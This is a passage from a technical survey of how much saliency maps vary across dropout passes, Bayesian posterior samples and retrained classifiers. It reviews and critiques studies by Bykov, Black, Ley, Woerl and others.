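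In a linear model with dropout on its weights, the gradient with respect to feature i in each pass is either its weight θᵢ or zero. Its mean is (1 − p)θᵢ and its standard deviation is |θᵢ|√(p(1 − p)). Ignoring sign, the coefficient of variation is therefore √(p/(1 − p)) for every feature, and the spread map is a rescaled copy of the mean map. The coefficient is 0.5 at the rate Roddan and colleagues used and 1 at the rate in the colonoscopy study. A feature whose weight the data barely constrain has the same relative spread as one whose weight they determine precisely. Deep networks are more complicated because each inner unit affects many pixels, but part of their spread may arise in the same way.

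Defenders of dropout accept that a fixed rate is a problem. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, call it a "degeneracy", because a network with a fixed rate can reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and small weights may not fit the data. They therefore learn each layer's rate during training. The training objective includes a term that pulls the rate towards 0.5, but this term loses influence as the dataset grows, so the rate can fall. Because a mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, they replace it during training with values that vary smoothly between 0 and 1.

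In a test on noisy points along a straight line, the spread of the predictions fell as the data grew from 10 to 10,000 points, and the learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. Osband and colleagues reply that the method has no guarantee of how quickly it improves or how close it gets to exact Bayesian inference. This defence does not apply to the importance maps above, because both studies fixed the rate in advance. Gal and colleagues note that most vision models use 0.5 because tuning the rate by hand takes too much computation.

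The choice of dropout rate can matter a great deal. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) reports in its appendix on dropout that a rate of 0.1 worked best on small images but did badly on the larger ImageNet dataset, where the experiments used 0.05. *Rate-In* (2024) adjusts the rates at test time and reaches similar values from different starting rates, but the user still has to choose how much information dropout may remove.

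Dropout's uncertainty can also fail to grow where training data are lacking. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted a curve after leaving a gap in the training data. Inside the gap, uncertainty grew for a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network but stayed about the same for dropout. It did grow when they combined dropout networks trained from different random starts. They used small networks and measured the uncertainty of predictions, not gradients, but the result favours separately trained networks like those in the clinical ensemble.

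The spread across dropout passes can be useful even when it does not come from a posterior. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) tested dropout on a network that outlines brain tumours in MRI scans and predicts their type. The average uncertainty generally rose with the dropout rate, and levelled off after 20 to 30 passes. Even so, wrong predictions tended to have higher uncertainty than correct ones, and a deep ensemble of five networks was about equally useful for finding errors. Ranking cases by uncertainty can therefore be informative even when the size of the uncertainty is arbitrary. This is harder to establish for a saliency map, because a diagnosis can be checked against the patient's tumour, while nobody knows the correct importance of each pixel in a colonoscopy image.

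## The distribution of explanations in Bayesian neural networks

If a network's weights follow a probability distribution, so does its saliency map for a given input. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) and *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) studied this distribution as a whole instead of reducing it to a mean and a standard deviation. Both also scored their maps numerically, which the colonoscopy studies did not do.

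Researchers sample the weights with dropout, from a deep ensemble, or from a Laplace approximation, which is a normal distribution centred on the trained weights with a covariance based on the curvature of the loss there. (NoiseGrad, a related method, multiplies the trained weights by random noise that does not come from a posterior.) These distributions are posteriors only in a loose sense. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, found that networks using common approximations, including Laplace's, update inconsistently and forget old data when new data arrive. The published version of *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2025) limits its conclusions to whichever approximation the user chooses.

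Most of the maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and distributes it backwards through the layers until it reaches the pixels. Under the basic rule, LRP-0, each unit j passes its relevance Rⱼ to the units i that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

For example, a unit with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 3 and −1 outputs 1. If its relevance is also 1, its inputs receive 3 and −2, which is each input times its gradient. The same holds for a whole ReLU network if the denominator includes each unit's bias.

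### The average map explains the average function

Let E be an explanation method that turns a function into a map at the input x. Suppose that E depends only on the function, not on how a network computes it, and that E is linear, so that E[af + bg] = aE[f] + bE[g] for any functions f and g and numbers a and b. If f̄ is the average of T sampled networks, then

E[f̄] = E[(1/T) Σₜ fₜ] = (1/T) Σₜ E[fₜ]

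Averaging the maps therefore gives the map of the average function. Plain gradients satisfy the conditions because differentiation is linear. Integrated gradients are linear too, as long as every network uses the same baseline. LRP-0 qualifies for ReLU networks because it equals the gradient times the input in those networks.

When the weights have a continuous distribution, the sum becomes an integral. ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient does not exist, but Bykov and colleagues prove that the identity still holds for almost every input. The kinks of any one network have zero volume, so a randomly drawn input has zero probability of lying on a kink of a randomly drawn network. Therefore, for almost every input, almost none of the networks have a kink there. The proof also takes for granted that the derivative can be moved inside the integral over the weights. This is valid if the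 steepest slope of each network near x has a finite average over the distribution.

The identity saves memory, because a program can compute one map at a time instead of holding all the networks at once to differentiate their average. It also means the mean map can be read as an explanation of the averaged model. But the averaged model is generally a different function from the single network with dropout switched off, so their maps can differ.

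The identity does not hold for absolute gradients because the absolute value is not linear. In the first section's table, for example, feature B has a mean absolute gradient of 1, although the gradient of the average function is zero.

With guided backpropagation, the average function does not determine the average map, because each map depends on how the network computes its function. At x = 1, the networks ReLU(x) and −ReLU(x) have guided maps of 1 and 0, which average to 0.5, although the average of the two functions is zero everywhere. A larger network that runs both and averages their outputs also has a guided map of 0.5, but a network with all its weights set to zero computes the same function and has a guided map of 0.

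A Bayesian network usually predicts the mean probability, but averaging the gradients of the logits, the raw class scores, explains the mean logit. Suppose one network has a logit of 0 and a gradient of 1, and another has a logit of 5 and a gradient of −2. The mean gradient of the logit is −0.5. The gradient of the probability p is the logit's gradient times p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and 0.0066 at a logit of 5, so the gradient of the mean probability is +0.118. A small increase in the feature therefore lowers the mean logit but raises the mean probability. Averaging the gradients of the probabilities would explain the mean probability, but Akita and colleagues found that gradients taken after the sigmoid gave worse maps.

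Rescaling each map before averaging also breaks the identity, and it can distort the spread. Fischer and Schneider (2020), in *On Feature Relevance Uncertainty*, combined LRP with dropout and called the method Monte Carlo relevance propagation. They ran 100 passes through the image classifier VGG-16 at a dropout rate of 0.5. Their propagation rule ignores negative weights, and they rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. For each pixel, they then computed the mean, the standard deviation, the mean divided by the standard deviation (the inverse of the coefficient of variation), and the product of the two, which they call confusion.

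In Fischer and Schneider's pictures of cats, dogs, birds and spiders, the mean relevance was highest on the head, and the standard deviation was high on legs, bodies and plumage. They suggest that the network is uncertain about features that related species share. They did not test this, and the rescaling could explain the pattern more simply. If the same pixel on the head has the highest relevance in every pass, its rescaled value is always 1, with a standard deviation of zero, even if its original relevance varied tenfold.

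They also argue that a network should not combine a confident prediction with high uncertainty about its features. But the Gaussian process with one observation combined a certain prediction with an uncertain gradient.

### Maps that fall into groups

A mean and standard deviation describe a single cluster of maps well, but the maps may form several clusters. For example, half of the sampled networks might recognise trousers by the left leg and half by the right, or half might use both legs and half neither. If a leg's saliency is 1 when a network uses it and 0 otherwise, each leg has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The two cases therefore have the same mean and standard deviation maps, although the networks behave differently, and no network's map resembles the mean.

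Bykov and colleagues looked for such groups in a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. They computed gradient maps for one image of trousers with dropout on, then grouped them with an algorithm called SpRAy:

1. Rescale the maps and reduce their resolution.
2. Link each map to its nearest neighbours, which turns the collection into a graph.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix. Completely separate groups each contribute an eigenvalue of zero, so the number of eigenvalues near zero, before a sudden jump, suggests the number of groups.
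4. Assign the maps to groups using the eigenvectors.

The algorithm found seven clusters, whose mean maps highlighted different parts of the image. Bykov and colleagues interpreted each cluster as a prediction strategy and its share of the maps as the strength of that strategy.

The clusters show that averaging can hide patterns, but it is less clear that they are strategies the network learned. The network's convolutional layers use dropout that removes whole channels at a rate of 0.5, so a cluster may simply contain the passes that lost the same influential channel. The evidence also comes from a single image, with no check of how many clusters the algorithm would find in maps that vary smoothly. The 2025 version of the paper is more cautious and presents the clusters as a way to explore the maps, without assuming that the clusters match separate peaks of the posterior. However, its introduction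 still claims that Bayesian networks use multiple strategies.

### Percentile maps

Bykov and colleagues also summarise the distribution by taking a percentile of the sampled relevance values at each pixel. In the 5th percentile map, which the 2021 paper calls the intersection, a pixel is positive only if about 95% of the sampled maps give it positive relevance. In the 95th percentile map, called the union, a pixel is positive if at least about 5% of the sampled maps do.

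VGG-16 classified one photograph as a castle, and ordinary LRP gave positive relevance to both the castle and a gas lamppost. In the 5th-percentile map, the castle stayed positive but the lamppost turned negative. The lamppost therefore counted towards the label in some sampled networks and against it in others.

If the relevance values are roughly normally distributed, percentile maps contain the same information as the mean and standard deviation, because the 5th percentile is the mean minus 1.64 standard deviations. For a pixel with a mean of 1, the 5th percentile is positive if the standard deviation is 0.5 and negative if it is 0.7. Percentiles can be more informative when the values form groups, but the networks are still ranked separately for each pixel. The 5th-percentile value of one pixel can therefore come from a different network than that of its neighbour, so the map as a whole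 may not match any network's explanation.

Extreme percentiles also need many samples. With 100 maps, an average of five values fall below the true 5th percentile, give or take about two. Bykov and colleagues found that 100 samples were enough for a coarse picture but expected the 1st percentile to need more.

The maps were tested by pixel-flipping, which replaces pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant, and tracks how quickly the score of the true class falls. A faster fall means the map better identifies the pixels the network depends on. On 1,000 handwritten digits and 300 photographs, the 5th-percentile map identified the most relevant pixels better than ordinary LRP. On the digits, the median map performed about as well as ordinary LRP. The 5th-percentile map's advantage was clearest in roughly the first 12% of pixels replaced, and it was worse at identifying moderately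 relevant pixels.

This is fairly good evidence that the spread contains useful information. In the linear dropout model of the previous section, the whole distribution of a feature's gradient scales with its weight, so taking a low percentile could not improve the ranking of the pixels. However, the score may fall partly because images with random pixels look unlike the training data.

### Digits on photographs

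To check the maps against a known location, Bykov and colleagues placed handwritten digits on randomly chosen photographs. The photographs are unrelated to the digits, so a network that has learned the task properly should rely only on the digit. They computed 100 maps for each of 10,000 test images using LRP-ε. This variant of LRP-0 adds a small constant to the denominator, so the identity for the mean map is not exact here.

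They used two scores. Localisation AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen digit pixel has higher relevance than a randomly chosen background pixel, so 0.5 is chance. Relevance mass is the share of all positive relevance that lies on the digit, and random maps score 0.25. The deep ensemble has no single-network baseline, because it has no single set of average weights.

| Map | AUC, ensemble | AUC, Laplace | AUC, dropout | Mass, ensemble | Mass, Laplace | Mass, dropout |
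|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 0.54 | 0.53 | – | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Intersection (5th percentile) | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Union (95th percentile) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union shows more of what the network has learned about the object, while the intersection picks out the pixels most likely to lie on it. Oddly, though, with dropout 91% of the average map's positive relevance falls on the digit, yet the map's AUC is no better than chance, and the intersection's is far below chance.

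The likely reason is that relevance can be positive or negative. Suppose the relevance of a digit pixel varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that of a background pixel with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 95th percentile is then 1.64 on the digit and 0.16 on the background, which gives an AUC of 1. The 5th percentile is −1.64 on the digit and −0.16 on the background, which gives an AUC of 0. The measured values are nearly symmetric in this way, since the AUCs of the union and intersection add up to about 1 for all three models.

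The union's high AUC therefore mainly shows that relevance varies most on the digit, perhaps only because relevance is large there. A fairer comparison would use the absolute relevance of a single network, which also ignores the sign and might score just as well.

The intersection's high relevance mass has a similar problem. The intersection keeps only the pixels that are positive in nearly every map, but a strict threshold on a single network's map would also remove weak background pixels. Bykov and colleagues did not compare the two methods with the same number of pixels kept. With the Laplace approximation, the intersection's relevance mass had a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.41 across images, which is almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean. Most images must therefore have scored close to 1 or close to 0, and the zeros probably come from images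 where the intersection kept no pixels.

The mean map did not improve on the single network's map. With dropout, its AUC and relevance mass were both slightly lower. With the Laplace approximation, its AUC was lower and its relevance mass was about the same.

Bykov and colleagues also trained a network to recognise cancer in microscope images of lung tissue from 200 patients. It classified 87% of test images correctly. Pathologists had marked individual cancer cells in some of the images. With dropout, the AUC for locating these cells was 0.65 for the single network, 0.66 for the average map, 0.61 for the 5th percentile, 0.68 for the median and 0.72 for the 99th percentile. Each varied by about 0.17 between images. Bykov and colleagues recommend low percentiles for finding the tissue most likely to be cancerous and high percentiles for screening, where missing a small tumour would be serious.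 The AUC rose steadily with the percentile, which suggests that relevance varies more on cancer cells than elsewhere, as it did on the digits.

### What a localisation score can validate

A correct map gets a low localisation score when the network relies on something other than the object it is supposed to recognise. For example, some photographs of horses in the PASCAL VOC dataset have a photographer's watermark, and earlier research had found that classifiers use it to recognise horses. Bykov and colleagues trained VGG-16 on this dataset and found positive relevance on the watermark even in the 5th-percentile map. If the classifier does use the watermark, this map is correct, but its localisation score would be lower because it highlights pixels outside the horse.

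The same example shows that samples can agree even when the network is not using sensible evidence. All the dropout passes come from one trained network, so a shortcut it learned in training can appear in nearly every map. A doctor who knew only that a region was positive in 95% of the maps could not tell whether the region showed a tumour or a label on the slide.

Localisation scores also do not show whether the spread is the right size, because multiplying every sampled map by ten would make the standard deviations ten times larger and leave both scores unchanged. A good score is also not evidence of whether the spread comes from limited training data or from the choice of dropout rate.

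Perturbing the input comes closer to testing what the network uses. The 2025 paper does not use such tests, on the grounds that they were designed for a single explanation per prediction and are not straightforward to apply to a distribution. But each percentile map is a single explanation, and the 2020 paper had already tested percentile maps by pixel-flipping.

### Averaged maps under attack

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly to change its classification. Even when the attack fails, the saliency map of an ordinary network can change a great deal. Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether averaging over a Bayesian network makes the map more stable. They measured what share of the pixels with the largest absolute relevance remained in that group after an attack. In a failed attack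 on one handwritten digit, the share for the top 30% of pixels was 0.46 for an ordinary network and 0.68 for the average of 100 samples from a Bayesian network.

Carbone and colleagues repeated the comparison on 500 test images from each of several datasets, sampling weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or by variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. On images of handwritten digits and clothing, the averaged maps were more stable than those of ordinary networks and of networks trained to resist attacks, even when the attacks targeted the explanation itself. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the improvement was modest. The researchers did not test dropout, because they saw no guarantee that it captures the full posterior.

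Their theoretical explanation starts from the idea that real images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Training data determine how the network's output changes along this surface but not how it changes away from it. An ordinary network can have steep gradients pointing off the surface, which can dominate its saliency map and give an attacker a direction to exploit.

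Carbone and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, the off-surface part of the gradient averages to zero over the posterior. They assume infinite data, an infinitely wide network, complete training and a prior that does not favour any of the functions that fit the data. Under these assumptions, every network that fits the data has a counterpart that agrees with it everywhere on the surface but has the opposite off-surface gradient. The two are equally probable, so their off-surface gradients cancel.

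For example, suppose that in all the data x₂ is zero and the output is exactly x₁, and that the model is f(x) = x₁ + wx₂. Every value of w fits the data perfectly. If the prior for w is symmetric around zero and has a finite mean, the average gradient is (1, 0), so the irrelevant second feature disappears from the mean map. This result requires a finite mean, which a flat prior over all real numbers does not have.

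The theorem concerns only the mean. In this model, the variance of the second feature's gradient is the prior variance of w, and further data with x₂ = 0 cannot reduce it. The spread map would therefore show that the gradient for x₂ varies across networks, although their predictions agree for every input of the kind they were trained on.

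## Retrained classifiers that agree on the label and differ in the gradient

Developers who retrain a classifier usually check that it is as accurate as the old one, but its saliency maps may still look quite different. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved that two classifiers can give every input the same label and have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. They also trained thousands of networks to measure how much gradients differ in practice, and tested whether averaging makes them more consistent.

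### Same labels, arbitrary gradients

Take a binary classifier whose label is the sign of a score h(x). Let g be any other function of the input that is continuous, piecewise differentiable and bounded above and below. For any margin, however narrow, Black and colleagues construct a new score ĥ. It has the same sign as h everywhere, and the same gradient as g wherever the input is farther than the margin from the decision boundary of h. The construction has three steps:

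1. Divide the input space into connected regions with a single label.
2. In each positive region, shift g up by a constant until it lies above zero. In each negative region, shift it down until it lies below zero.
3. Within the margin, multiply the shifted function by a factor that falls from 1 at the edge of the margin to 0 at the boundary, so that the pieces join up.

Adding a constant to a function does not change its gradient, so outside the margin ĥ has the gradient of g.

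For example, let h(x) = x₁ and g(x) = sin x₂. Outside the margin, ĥ is sin x₂ + 1.1 where x₁ is positive and sin x₂ − 1.1 where x₁ is negative. Both classifiers decide by the sign of x₁ alone. But the gradient of h is (1, 0), while the gradient of ĥ there is (0, cos x₂), so the saliency map of ĥ highlights only x₂, which never affects the label. The feature x₁ influences ĥ only inside the margin, where ĥ changes steeply. Integrated gradients can detect this influence if their path crosses the boundary. From the baseline (−1, 0) to the input (1, 0), ĥ rises from −1.1 to 1.1, and integrated gradients attribute the full increase of 2.2 to x₁.

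The theorem guarantees equal labels but not equal scores. At the point (3, 0), a sigmoid would turn h into a probability of 95% and ĥ into one of 75%. Black and colleagues reason that models with identical predictions are likely to have similar loss. That is true of the error rate, but networks usually train on cross-entropy, which depends on the probabilities and can tell the two apart. If two scores were equal throughout a region, their gradients would have to be equal there too, because a derivative depends only on nearby values. (Scores that are merely close can still have very different gradients.)

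Equal scores on all the data are a weaker condition, because the data may occupy only a thin surface, as Carbone and colleagues assume for images. *Position* (McCormick, 2026) describes the same problem in high-dimensional scientific data. Tables with categories are a common case. Suppose every applicant is either a homeowner or a tenant, and one column is 1 for homeowners while another is 1 for tenants. A linear model with weights 1 and 0 and no intercept scores homeowners 1 and tenants 0, and so does one with weights 0 and −1 and an intercept of 1. The models agree on every possible applicant, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, −1), so their maps highlight different columns. Only the difference between the two columns' gradients is the same in both models.

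How much the gradients differ also depends on which output is differentiated. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss. The added function cancels in the difference between two logits, so the gradient of that difference stays the same.

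### A new seed, or one training example changed

The theorem shows that such pairs of classifiers exist, but not that training produces them. To test whether it does, Black and colleagues used five tables of financial, census or medical data and two sets of images. For each table, they trained 500 networks that differed only in the random seed for the initial weights, and another 500 that differed only by one training example. For each image set, they trained 200 of each kind. Accuracy usually varied very little. On Taiwanese Credit, a dataset on credit-card default, it averaged 82.0% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

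They then drew 24 networks at random and computed a plain gradient map from each for every test input. For each of the 276 pairs of networks, they measured the share of the top five features that the two maps had in common. This share is hard to interpret alone because some features may score highly for almost every input, so they also compared the maps of different inputs within one network as a baseline.

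| Dataset | Different inputs, one network | Same input, different seeds | Same input, one training example changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Adult | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

(The baseline is for the networks with different seeds. For the others it was almost the same, except on Seizure, where it was 0.09.)

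On German Credit, two networks shared an average of 1.35 of their top five features for the same applicant, compared with a baseline of 1.0 for two different applicants in one network. On Seizure, a dataset of brain-wave recordings, the networks classified about 98% of recordings correctly, but the overlap between networks was no higher than the baseline, so high accuracy doesn't imply stable gradients.

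The overlap on Taiwanese Credit is much higher, at 0.76, but the baseline is already 0.55. Two random choices of five from its 32 columns would overlap by only 0.16 on average. Much of the agreement must therefore come from features that score highly for nearly everyone, and is weak evidence about the particular applicant.

Some of the disagreement may be less serious than it appears from these numbers. The 178 features in Seizure are successive points in a recording, so two networks that respond to the same wave one step apart could have no top features in common. In German Credit, 20 attributes become 61 columns, which creates the problem of the homeowners and tenants. The comparison also includes inputs on which the networks predict different labels. At least one pair of networks disagreed on the label for 57% of the German Credit test set, but for only 6% of the Seizure test set, so conflicting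 labels cannot explain the low overlap on Seizure.

The two image sets gave opposite results. On Fashion-MNIST, maps of different images from one network had a visual similarity score of 0.50, while maps of the same image from networks with different seeds scored only 0.25. By this measure, the map depended more on the network than on the item of clothing. On microscope images of colorectal tissue, the scores were 0.18 and 0.82, respectively. The tissue networks all started from the same pretrained model, which probably explains much of their agreement.

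### Averaging the gradients and abstaining on split votes

Black and colleagues next drew separate ensembles of 5 to 20 networks and averaged the gradients within each. They took every network's gradient towards the class that the majority predicted. In a binary classifier, the gradient of one class's probability is the negative of the other's. If ten networks predicted approval of a loan and five predicted refusal, using each network's own prediction would mix gradients towards approval with gradients towards refusal.

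Averaging roughly doubled the agreement between maps on their main measures. Simple arithmetic predicts a large improvement. Suppose that each map is a common map plus an independent deviation, and that the maps of two single networks have a correlation of r. The correlation between the averages of two ensembles of n networks is then

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

On German Credit r was 0.28, which gives a correlation of 0.85 for ensembles of 15.

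A selective ensemble also abstains when the vote is too close. It applies a two-sided binomial test to the votes for the two leading classes and returns a label only if the p-value is at most 0.05. With two classes, a label needs at least nine votes from ten networks, or at least fifteen from twenty. Five networks are too few, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625. For any input, the ensemble has at most a 5% probability of returning a label other than the one that training most often produces.

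In the experiments, no two selective ensembles returned different labels for the same test input. Ensembles of 20 networks abstained on 16.5% of German Credit applicants and on less than 4% of the inputs in every other dataset.

Abstaining also raised the average agreement between gradient maps, most noticeably on German Credit. The average rises because inputs with split votes are left out, while the maps of the remaining inputs do not change. The abstention test uses only the labels. On Seizure, ensembles of 20 abstained on 1.4% of recordings, although the gradients of single networks agreed no better than the baseline. A unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that a map is stable. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, cite earlier work which found that neither disagreement in predictions nor epistemic uncertainty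 reliably indicates disagreement in explanations.

### A stable average can be wrong

Black and colleagues note that the label a training procedure produces most often may be wrong. Similarly, as an ensemble grows, its average gradient map approaches the mean map of the training procedure. This helps in reproducing a result, but the mean map may not identify the features that matter in the world.

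Ley and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the initial weights. The saliency maps of larger ensembles agreed more. On Give Me Some Credit, a loan-default dataset, the median probability that two models gave a person the same top five features with the same signs rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for ensembles of 20. To avoid training so many networks, Ley and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of each one and averaged over the noisy copies. As they increased the noise, agreement between the maps could keep rising while test accuracy fell. In the extreme case, a network's output does not depend on its input, so its gradient is zero everywhere and its map is perfectly stable.

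They also averaged gradients over noisy inputs, as SmoothGrad does. On a dataset of home-equity loans, two single networks still shared only 65% of their top five features with the same sign. This suggests that small fluctuations in each function are not the only source of disagreement.

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five networks on an artificial function in which x₁ and x₂ play exactly the same role. All five predicted it well. The researchers computed Shapley values at a point where x₁ = x₂, so the correct values for the two features are equal. The average attribution was 4.65 for x₂ and 3.90 for x₁. Four networks ranked x₂ first, and the fifth, which had the second-lowest test error, ranked x₁ first.

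Laberge and colleagues conclude that users cannot tell from the variance of each attribution which comparisons between features to trust. However, if the attributions vary independently, the reported variances of 0.46 and 0.34 imply a standard error of about 0.4 for the difference between the two averages. The difference of 0.75 is less than twice that, so it could be due to chance. It would be better to compute the difference within each network, which accounts for any tendency for one attribution to rise as the other falls.

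### Attributions across equally accurate models

The Rashomon set contains the models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best. Laberge and colleagues propose reporting only statements that hold for every model in the set. In their example, they report that x₁ and x₂ both matter more than x₃, but they do not rank x₁ against x₂. The approach is cautious, since a statement is dropped if it is false for even one model. They can check agreement across the whole set for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but their method does not cover neural networks.

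When features are correlated, some disagreement may be unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two features that are interchangeable in the data. Swapping them in a model swaps their attributions but leaves the expected loss unchanged, so any model that relies more on one feature has an equally good counterpart that relies more on the other. Training can avoid this ambiguity if it is biased towards one of the features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach, fixing the list of concepts and the attribution baseline before training. Models from different runs then have explanations in the same terms, though their weights still differ.

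The source of randomness also matters. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained sets of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the training data, or only in the dropout masks used during training. In a fourth set, all three varied. Unlike Black and colleagues, they compared gradients only when two networks predicted the same class, so conflicting labels cannot explain the differences between gradients.

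On three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between top features the most, and varying everything had a similar effect. Changing only the data order or the dropout masks left more overlap. This is a reason to expect Monte Carlo dropout, which uses a single trained network, to miss part of the variation. On two image datasets, the sources differed less and the overlap hardly depended on the tolerance, so keeping only the most accurate networks would not have made their maps agree. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting any averaged attribution with a standard deviation or with how often each feature appears among the top ones.

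Even a deep ensemble covers only one architecture. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared Shapley values between models that predicted the same labels on 24 datasets. The rank correlation between the two sets of attributions was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. Attributions agreed more between models of the same type than between models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models. A tree can represent interactions between features that a linear model cannot, so the two may compute quite different scores even when their labels match, and their attributions should then differ.

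Many programs estimate Shapley values by random sampling, so their explanations can differ even when the model is fixed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) varied the seed of the model and the seed of the explainer separately. On small datasets such as German Credit, retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explainer, but on two larger datasets rerunning the explainer caused more. Computing a plain gradient involves no such sampling, so repeating it for a fixed network and input adds no sampling disagreement.

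## Thirty image classifiers that differ only in training randomness

Averaging saliency maps over retrained networks works best when the maps have a lot in common and differ little. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, compared these similarities and differences for image classifiers. In each setting, they trained 30 networks on the same data, changing only the initial weights and the random choices during training, such as the order of the images. They then computed the mean and standard deviation of the 30 saliency maps for each validation image.

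The experiments used three convolutional architectures, VGG19, ResNet18 and the much deeper ResNet101, and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Imagenette contains ten classes of photographs from ImageNet, used here at 128 × 128 pixels. The 30 ResNet18 networks trained on Imagenette were between 87.4% and 89.1% accurate, so there was little reason to prefer one network's map to another's based on accuracy.

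### Noise larger than the signal

Woerl and colleagues summarise the maps of an image by a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the norm of the mean map by the norm of the standard-deviation map:

R = ‖m‖ / ‖s‖ = √(Σᵢ mᵢ²) / √(Σᵢ sᵢ²)

When the ratio is below 1, a single network's map typically contains more noise than signal. The ratio can hide large differences between features. For the four models and three features in the first section's table, it is about 1.0 because feature B contributes nearly all of the noise. Feature A's standard deviation is only 7% of its mean.

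Besides plain and integrated gradients, they tested several popular methods. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a convolutional layer by their average gradients. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on partly masked images, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. They applied SmoothGrad on top of integrated gradients. The table gives the average ratio over validation images.

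| Method | VGG19, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet101, CIFAR-10 | VGG19, Imagenette | ResNet18, Imagenette | ResNet101, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.436 | 0.555 | 0.435 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.612 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.627 | 0.789 | 0.878 | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.816 | 1.593 | 1.373 | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |
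| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.612 | 1.112 | 0.680 | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| SHAP | 0.252 | 0.365 | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.453 | 0.628 | 0.554 | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| LIME | 0.609 | 0.772 | 0.826 | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |

Plain gradients had signal-to-noise ratios between 0.44 and 0.59, so the noise was about twice the signal. SHAP had the lowest ratio in every setting. Only Grad-CAM exceeded 1, and even its top-layer version did not do so for VGG19 on CIFAR-10.

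Woerl and colleagues suggest that SHAP may score low because it is good at picking out the features a particular network uses, which would make differences between networks more visible. Sampling inside the explainer may also contribute, and repeated runs on a single network would have shown how much. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), changing the explainer's seed altered the importance scores much less than changing the model's seed, but that test used counterfactual explanations of student data.

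A low ratio could also come from fine-grained variation that would not change how anyone reads the map. Woerl and colleagues therefore also compared the methods by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, and got much the same ranking on four images. They also inspected maps by eye and found that, for a photograph of a golf ball, the areas two networks highlighted hardly overlapped. They chose such examples for their variability, so the examples show that networks can disagree about large regions but not how often this happens.

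### The noise that remains in a mean of thirty maps

The mean of 30 maps still contains some noise, which inflates the ratio. Woerl and colleagues do not correct for this, but a correction follows from their definition. If m and s are the true mean and standard-deviation maps, and the T networks are independent draws, the squared norm of the estimated mean map is on average

‖m‖² + ‖s‖²/T

The measured ratio is therefore about √(R² + 1/T), where R is the true ratio. With 30 networks and no signal, it would still be √(1/30), or about 0.18.

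SHAP's score of 0.252 for VGG19 on CIFAR-10 is not far above this. Subtracting 1/30 from its square and taking the square root gives a true ratio of about 0.17, so noise makes up slightly more than half of the squared norm of SHAP's mean map. The correction is smaller for plain gradients, lowering their range from 0.44–0.59 to 0.40–0.56. These figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over many images.

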